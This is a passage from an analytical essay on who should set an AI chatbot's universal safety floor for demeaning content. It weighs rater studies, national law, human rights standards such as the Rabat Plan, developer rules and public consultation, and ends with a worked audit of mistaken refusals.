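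The paper describes this as separating universal safety from local appropriateness, but its safety ratings are also local. Raters decide whether a reply encourages harm, danger or illegal acts "within the legal and social context" of the place. Advice to pack an e-cigarette for a trip is unremarkable in most countries but unsafe for Singapore, where importing one is illegal. Pluralis therefore has two local standards, one of which relies heavily on law, and a floor built from its safety ratings would differ between countries.

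The categories also overlap. Hate speech, which includes demeaning people because of a protected characteristic, counts as a safety problem. Stereotyping, which includes biased depictions of people from a region or a marginalized community, counts as a problem of appropriateness. The joke about the stingy neighbors fits both definitions, so a rater could classify it as a safety problem, like violent crime and weapons, or as a problem of appropriateness, like the clock.

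The severity scales don't settle where offense ends and harm begins. The inappropriateness scale runs from mild stereotypes, which cause "eye-rolls, not outrage", through direct insults to marginalized groups, to replies that break strict local laws or worsen deep conflicts between communities. Replies at the top of this scale are plainly harmful. One example reply, which recommends a pit bull as a pet in Taiwan, gets the maximum score on both scales, presumably because Taiwan restricts the breed.

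Agreement among raters varied widely between places. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement from the second section, was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore but only 0.35–0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In Korea, it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. Three people judged each reply, and in Bangladesh the whole team was three trained volunteers, so high agreement there may not reflect the wider population. Parrish and colleagues don't report whether people agreed more about safety than about appropriateness, the comparison most needed before limiting the floor to safety.

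### Can a floor avoid people's opinions?

If raters can't agree on the line, a developer might try to build the floor from things that don't depend on raters. This is how Kazeev and Phan defend their floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They argue that each item has an external benchmark, meaning something other than public opinion that a developer can check it against:

- **Accuracy** answers to reality. A developer can test it by scoring a model's forecasts.
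- **Competence** answers to results, such as whether a business plan produces a working business.
- **Honesty** answers to what the model itself treats as likely. A developer can rephrase a question many times and check whether the model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities.
- **Lawfulness** answers to whether rules apply to everyone predictably, which researchers can assess without endorsing each particular law.

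Kazeev and Phan say that values such as views on gender roles have no such benchmark, so a developer can only count opinions about them. They also argue that people with very different goals have reason to accept accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because these help with almost any goal.

They consider the objection that this floor is itself a product of Western culture, and cite *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) for it. *Label from Somewhere* argues that every label comes from a person with a particular background, and that training data misleads people when it hides this. The researchers asked 30 crowdworkers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, highlight the words that mattered and explain how their identity had shaped their view. They then interviewed five of the crowdworkers.

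The skincare advertisement promised flawless skin. One woman who was unhappy with her skin wrote that the line made her feel good. Another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough. A third participant rated the job advertisement very fair, but on reflection noticed that it asked for native English speakers, which would exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly.

The study can't show how often background affects a label, because the researchers instructed people to connect their judgments to their identity and deliberately filled the texts with gender cues. It also covered only fairness, and Arzberger and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work for harm or dignity.

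Its main claim doesn't refute Kazeev and Phan either. A person's background can explain why they noticed the language requirement, but the requirement excludes fluent bilingual speakers no matter who notices it, so a judgment shaped by someone's background can still be correct. Kazeev and Phan concede that the choice to rely on external benchmarks belongs to a tradition. They claim only that, once a developer has made that choice, the answers don't depend on a vote.

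This is a good defense of the four items, but it doesn't help the neighbors much. As the fifth section showed, a legal joke doesn't clearly violate any of the four, and none of them covers what happens to the neighbors.

Their test for what may vary between cultures leads to the same result. A value may vary if no external benchmark makes one side clearly correct and both sides are compatible with the floor. Tolerance for ethnic jokes seems to meet both conditions, so the man's community could set its own standard. The test also seems to permit the misogyny that Kazeev and Phan reject, since views on gender roles have no benchmark either.

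They partly allow for this by noting, in their discussion of lawfulness, that safety limits on lawful but harmful replies remain in place. Those limits could cover the joke, but they aren't among the four items and have no benchmark. A developer who adopted them would have to decide what counts as harmful, which the benchmarks were meant to avoid.

A developer could add a benchmark for harm based on events such as lost flats, lost jobs and assaults, which researchers can count whatever anyone thinks of the joke. This would be better than asking raters to guess. But it would miss harms that are hard to count, such as the loss of standing that concerned Waldron, and people would still have to judge those harms and decide which losses are wrongful.

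### A blurred line and clear cases

Harm and offense are still different things. *Feinberg on Offense*, a set of Pomona College course notes, points out that the line between them isn't always obvious, but that plenty of cases fall clearly on one side or the other.

The three HateXplain raters agreed on about half of the posts, but that doesn't show that half were clear cases. If every post divided the public 80 to 20 between two labels, three randomly chosen raters would still all agree on $0.8^3 + 0.2^3 = 52\%$ of them. Agreement among three people therefore can't distinguish a clear case from one on which a fifth of the public disagrees.

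Better evidence comes from cases where theories that otherwise disagree reach the same verdict. If a chatbot gives a stalker his victim's address, Mill would call it harm to others, and Feinberg would call it a wrongful setback to her interests. Kazeev and Phan would rule it out as help with a crime, and no defender of free speech needs to protect it. If the same chatbot swears in a story for an adult who asked for swearing, none of them has a reason to object. A developer can prohibit the first response under the shared safety floor and leave the second to the user without a theory that covers every case in between.

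A developer can still refuse to tell the joke. But because the man's community and the neighbors disagree about whether it is harmful, the developer can't justify the refusal just by saying that the floor forbids harm.

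## Who should decide where the floor lies?

Several bodies should share the decision, because none of the obvious candidates would decide well alone. International human rights standards are a good source for outer limits, such as a ban on inciting violence, but they don't settle whether to allow texts like the joke about the stingy neighbors. In practice, the developer decides those cases. People can accept its decisions more easily if it explains them publicly and lets anyone affected challenge them.

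Two tests help to compare the candidates. The floor should protect targeted groups, including people who never use the chatbot. The people it binds, such as the man who wants the joke, should also be able to accept it. They can do this without agreeing with it, just as a politician can accept losing a fair election.

### National law

A developer could refuse whatever the law forbids in the user's country, but the floor would then differ between countries. In Germany, for example, anyone who publicly denies or downplays Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the peace faces up to five years in prison, according to the German Criminal Code as recorded in the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's legislation database (*قاعدة بيانات التشريعات*). In the United States, the First Amendment protects the same statement. The Supreme Court lets the state punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if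 they intend to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed.

A chatbot that followed local law would refuse to write a Holocaust denial pamphlet for a user in Berlin but could write it for one in Boston. The user in Boston could post it online, where survivors' families in Berlin might read it. A floor set by each user's country does little to protect people from texts requested in other countries.

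Even strict laws may not cover the joke. German law also punishes assaulting the human dignity of part of the population by insulting or maliciously maligning that group, but a mild joke at dinner is unlikely to qualify. Because the ban on denial covers public statements and the spreading of written material, it's unclear how it applies to a chatbot that answers one person in private.

In some countries, the law itself threatens the targeted group. Kazeev and Phan cite a count of 67 countries that criminalize consensual same-sex activity. They also point out that some governments require AI models to endorse particular claims, so developers must either comply or leave the market.

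National law does better on the second test, at least in democracies, where people can vote lawmakers out and challenge laws in court. Germans have argued about their own ban, and the legal magazine *JUSTICE* describes doubts about whether it is a "general" law, as the constitution requires, because it singles out one attitude toward one kind of regime. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted a related ban on glorifying Nazi rule as an exception justified by Germany's history. That argument may persuade Germans, but it gives a user in Boston less reason to accept the same limit.

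### Human rights standards

International standards could provide a floor that is the same everywhere. More than 170 countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that requires them to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. In 2011, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) organized workshops in four regions to examine how countries apply this rule. According to OHCHR's *Informe de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas* (2013), about 45 experts took part in these workshops and a final meeting in Rabat, Morocco, which adopted the Rabat Plan of Action in October 2012.

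The plan contains a six-part test for deciding when incitement is serious enough to be a crime. According to UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center, a US human rights organization, a statement must meet all six criteria. Courts apply such a test to something a person has already said, but a chatbot has to decide before anyone has used its text, so it lacks much of the information the test requires.

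| Criterion | What a chatbot usually knows |
|---|---|
| Social and political context | General background, perhaps out of date |
| Who the speaker is | Only what the user reveals |
| The speaker's intent | Only what the request suggests |
| Content and form | The full text |
| Extent and magnitude | Rarely how many people will see the text |
| Likelihood of action against the group, and how soon | Rarely more than a guess |

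An international test also needs local judgment. The *Hate speech severity assessment* from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, is based on the Rabat test and stresses that whoever applies it needs a deep understanding of the language, culture and politics involved.

The threshold is deliberately high. The Asia Pacific Forum, a network of national human rights institutions, notes that the plan treats criminal penalties as a last resort. The post urging attacks on the neighbors could meet the threshold if an influential person published it at a tense moment. OHCHR distinguishes between speech that should be a crime, speech that may justify a civil suit, and speech that deserves no legal penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. The joke would not meet the threshold for a crime and most likely belongs in the last category. A developer that took its whole floor from the Rabat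 test would therefore leave the joke to each group's own standard.

The standards are more useful for writing a rule about demeaning texts than for deciding whether to have one. OHCHR says restrictions should protect people from hostility, discrimination or violence, not protect religions or institutions from criticism. This would help with the veto problem from the fourth section. Muslims would keep their protection against incitement but couldn't block a woman's criticism of the family that forced her to wear a hijab.

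The plan also warns that vague laws can hurt the people they should protect. It describes a pervasive pattern in which authorities fail to prosecute real incitement but use incitement laws to persecute minorities. A developer that banned anything "hateful" without defining the word could make a similar but milder mistake, as automated filters do when they flag ordinary posts in African American English.

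Many governments have agreed to the treaty, but not all on the same terms. The United States joined with a reservation that rejects any duty under this article to restrict free speech. Interpretations also differ. The Asia Pacific Forum lists "incorrect interpretations of past events" among examples of speech that should not be restricted, which seems to count against laws that ban Holocaust denial. But in 1996 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, upheld France's conviction of the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson, partly because his statements could strengthen antisemitic feelings.

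### Developers

The developer decides by default any question that the law and human rights standards leave open. A developer can apply one rule in every country, which no legislature can do. But Kirk and colleagues point out that companies may base their limits on strategic priorities or profit as well as on ethics.

A company can also change its standards. On January 7, 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, rewrote its rules on hateful conduct. The new rules explicitly allowed users to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta also dropped a ban on describing women as household objects or property. It argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what others can say on television or in Congress.

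The rules applied worldwide, so gay users in Warsaw and Nairobi lost the same protection on the same day. A single standard prevents one group's leniency from exposing another group to abuse, but it also lets one company lower the floor for everybody. The one-way rule from the fifth section would not have helped, because it doesn't stop the company from moving the shared standard.

A company can raise the floor just as quickly. In 2020 Facebook banned Holocaust denial worldwide, although US law allows it. A rule change alone doesn't show how much more abuse people saw afterward, because that also depends on enforcement and on what users write.

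Still, the episode shows that a company's promise of a fixed floor guarantees little. OpenAI's rule against hateful content has a similar weakness because the company can rewrite it, even though nobody can override it in a conversation.

Developers also do poorly on the second test. Users who disliked Meta's new rules could close their accounts, but other people could still write about them. The same was true of people who had never had an account, and they had no account to close. In April 2025, Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up and funds to review its decisions, criticized it for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing what human rights review, if any, it had done beforehand.

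### Asking the public

Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, was an early attempt to let the public write a chatbot's rules. About 1,000 US adults used Polis, an online tool, to propose 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into principles and trained a small model to follow them.

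Participants agreed that an AI should not be dangerous or hateful. Their principles tended to describe good behavior more than forbid bad behavior. They also emphasized impartiality and access for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's own principles did. The two sets overlapped by roughly half. In tests, the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's, and people rated the two models about equal in helpfulness and harmlessness.

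The agreement about hateful replies is encouraging, but like OpenAI's ban on demeaning language, it leaves open whether the joke counts.

The method for finding agreement also matters. Polis sorts participants into clusters that vote alike, and its measure of consensus is roughly the product of the clusters' rates of agreement:

$$\text{consensus} = \prod_{k} p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of cluster $k$ that agrees with a statement. Suppose 95% of one cluster and 50% of an equally large one support a strict rule against demeaning jokes, while 70% of each support a vague rule about being polite. The strict rule has more supporters overall (72.5% against 70%) but scores lower (0.475 against 0.49). The measure favors statements that no cluster strongly dislikes.

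That would protect the neighbors if they formed their own cluster, because they could block any rule that they nearly all opposed. But the clusters depend on votes, and a small group that votes like other people on most subjects won't get its own. Suppose 50 neighbors belong to a cluster of 500 that votes on the statement that an AI should tell any joke a user requests. If 10% of the neighbors and 80% of the others agree, the cluster's agreement is 73%, only seven points lower than it would be without the neighbors.

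Wu and Bodhwani say that a collective constitution can be valuable, but that we shouldn't assume it preserves the full range of disagreement. The participants were also all American, so people elsewhere had no reason to feel that they had been consulted.

OpenAI tried something similar in 2025 with more than 1,000 people from many countries. It compared their views on how models should behave with its published rules, then adopted some of the resulting proposals and declined others. Such exercises are a good way to find where a company's rules differ from public opinion, but the company still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers.

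### A rule for everyone or a setting for each person?

The public may not want a common rule at all. In *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, Jhaver and Zhang (2023) surveyed 984 US adults about social media in November 2022. They asked whether platforms should remove certain posts for everybody, whether platforms should give each user a setting to filter such posts, and which option respondents would choose if they could have only one.

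| Type of post | Support removal for everyone | Support personal settings | Would pick personal settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 72.8% | 69.9% | 52.4% |
| Violent content | 73.1% | 72.6% | 52.0% |
| Sexually explicit content | 66.2% | 72.1% | 55.3% |

Most people liked both removal and personal settings. For hate speech, the figures imply that at least 43% supported both. Jhaver and Zhang conclude that people prefer personal settings for all three types of post, but the evidence is too weak to show this for hate speech and violence. With 984 respondents, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so those results are consistent with an even split. People who wanted no filtering also had to pick personal settings, which they could then switch off.

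The survey's definition of hate speech included stereotyping and insulting people because of their identity, so it would cover the joke. But respondents didn't see any examples, so they may have been thinking of something much worse.

Respondents who thought such posts had more influence on other people were less likely to choose personal settings. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much seeing the posts influences their own attitudes and behavior and how much it influences other people's. For hate speech, the averages were 3.89 for themselves and 5.28 for others. Each extra point for others multiplied the odds of choosing personal settings by 0.735, so a 50% chance would become about 42%. The link was weaker for sexual content, where a 50% chance would become about 46%.

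This fits the distinction between a shared floor and adjustable thresholds. People seem more willing to give up personal control when they believe a text changes how others think and act.

The survey doesn't show that these beliefs are accurate. On average, people can't be much less easily influenced than other people, so respondents probably overestimated the effect on others, underestimated the effect on themselves, or both. The survey also covered influence on readers, which isn't the same as harm to the people a post is about. And because everything was measured at a single point in time, the results can't show that concern for others causes people to prefer a common rule.

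Strong supporters of free speech also had 2.7 times the odds of choosing personal settings for hate speech. Each step from "strong Democrat" toward "strong Republican" on a seven-point scale raised the odds by about 16%, so strong Republicans had roughly 2.5 times the odds of strong Democrats. A common rule on hate speech would therefore be harder for some Americans to accept than for others. There was no significant difference between White respondents and others, so the survey provides no evidence that racial minorities especially wanted platforms to decide.

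Another survey experiment, *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, asked 2,564 people what to do about posts that denied the Holocaust, climate change or an election result, or that opposed vaccination. Most prioritized removing harmful misinformation over protecting free speech. Severe consequences again made people more willing to remove a post.

Jhaver and Zhang suggest that platforms could ban less borderline content and let people filter it for themselves. They count content as borderline if people don't expect it to affect others much, so the joke would count only if most people thought it harmless to the neighbors. They also assume in their survey that the platform has already decided which posts are hate speech, but whether the joke is hate speech is the question in dispute.

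### When the majority favors exclusion

The democratic objection to a fixed floor is that it binds people who never agreed to it, whereas counting preferences at least gives everyone a say. If most of the man's community, or even most people in the world, see nothing wrong with the joke, a few employees of a technology company seem to have no right to overrule them.

Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often endorsed exclusion. They distinguish the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the rules it produces, since a fair vote can still produce a rule that treats some people as inferior. They also doubt that training on ratings is democratic, because in practice it follows the preferences of whichever raters a developer could afford to hire.

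The reply shows that majority approval isn't enough, because the people a rule exposes to abuse may be too few to win a vote on their own protection. If the neighbors are 5% of the population, their protection depends on whether other people care about them. The surveys suggest that many people do, but it would be risky for the neighbors to rely on that.

However, the reply doesn't show that companies would choose better. A majority can be wrong about the neighbors, and so can Meta. Many democracies handle this problem by writing basic rights into a constitution that ordinary majorities can't override but that people can amend through a slower process. A floor could work the same way. No group's ratings could lower it, but people could revise its wording under known rules.

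Kazeev and Phan are wary of leaving the floor's content to negotiation, because if the parties hold exclusionary values, the procedure may endorse them. This is a good reason to take the outer limit from human rights standards before consulting anyone, but a weaker reason not to consult people about the joke, since neither those standards nor Kazeev and Phan's four requirements clearly settle that case.

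### Publishing the floor and letting people challenge it

People who disagree about the joke can still agree on how a developer should make and change its rules. Kazeev and Phan think a developer could publish each version of the floor and let outsiders challenge it without any new institution, because public benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already influence how developers set their limits.

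When a developer gives reasons for a refusal, people have something specific to challenge. If it says it refuses the joke because such jokes make landlords warier of the neighbors, the man can ask for evidence. If it says it doesn't want its product to demean people, evidence about landlords is irrelevant, but he can ask why the chatbot tells jokes about bald professors.

Keeping old versions of the rules public makes changes visible. Journalists could list what Meta had removed from its rules because the earlier wording was still available, but by then the new rules were in force. Before a change takes effect, a developer could publish the proposal, notify the groups that stand to lose protection and answer their objections. An urgent change that adds protection could take effect at once and go through the same review afterward.

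Challenges also need somebody independent to hear them. OHCHR calls an independent judiciary vital for deciding incitement cases. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, but its policy advice isn't binding, so it could criticize the 2025 changes but not reverse them. The right to complain should extend to people who don't use the product, because the neighbors may have the strongest objection to a joke they didn't request. The man's community needs the same right, or it will have little reason to accept the outcome.

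Finally, a developer can report whom the floor restricts. In their survey of work up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting what a safety rule forbids, who defined it and whether it suppresses some populations disproportionately. They add that the rule may need public participation or institutional approval in high-stakes settings, and that developers shouldn't choose it only because it predicts people's ratings well.

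A disproportionate effect isn't always unfair. A rule against demeaning the neighbors should block more requests from people who demean them more often. Developers therefore need to separate correct refusals from mistaken ones. In an invented audit, the rule blocks 40 of every 1,000 requests from the man's community and 30 of every 1,000 from people who write in a minority dialect. Reviewers find that 36 of the 40 refusals were correct, but only 6 of the 30. The dialect writers face six times as many mistaken refusals, 24 against 4, even though fewer of their requests are blocked.

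An audit like this requires knowing which users belong to which group, and people in a persecuted minority may not want a company to have that information. The developer could instead pay willing members of each group to write test requests and then review the refusals with them.
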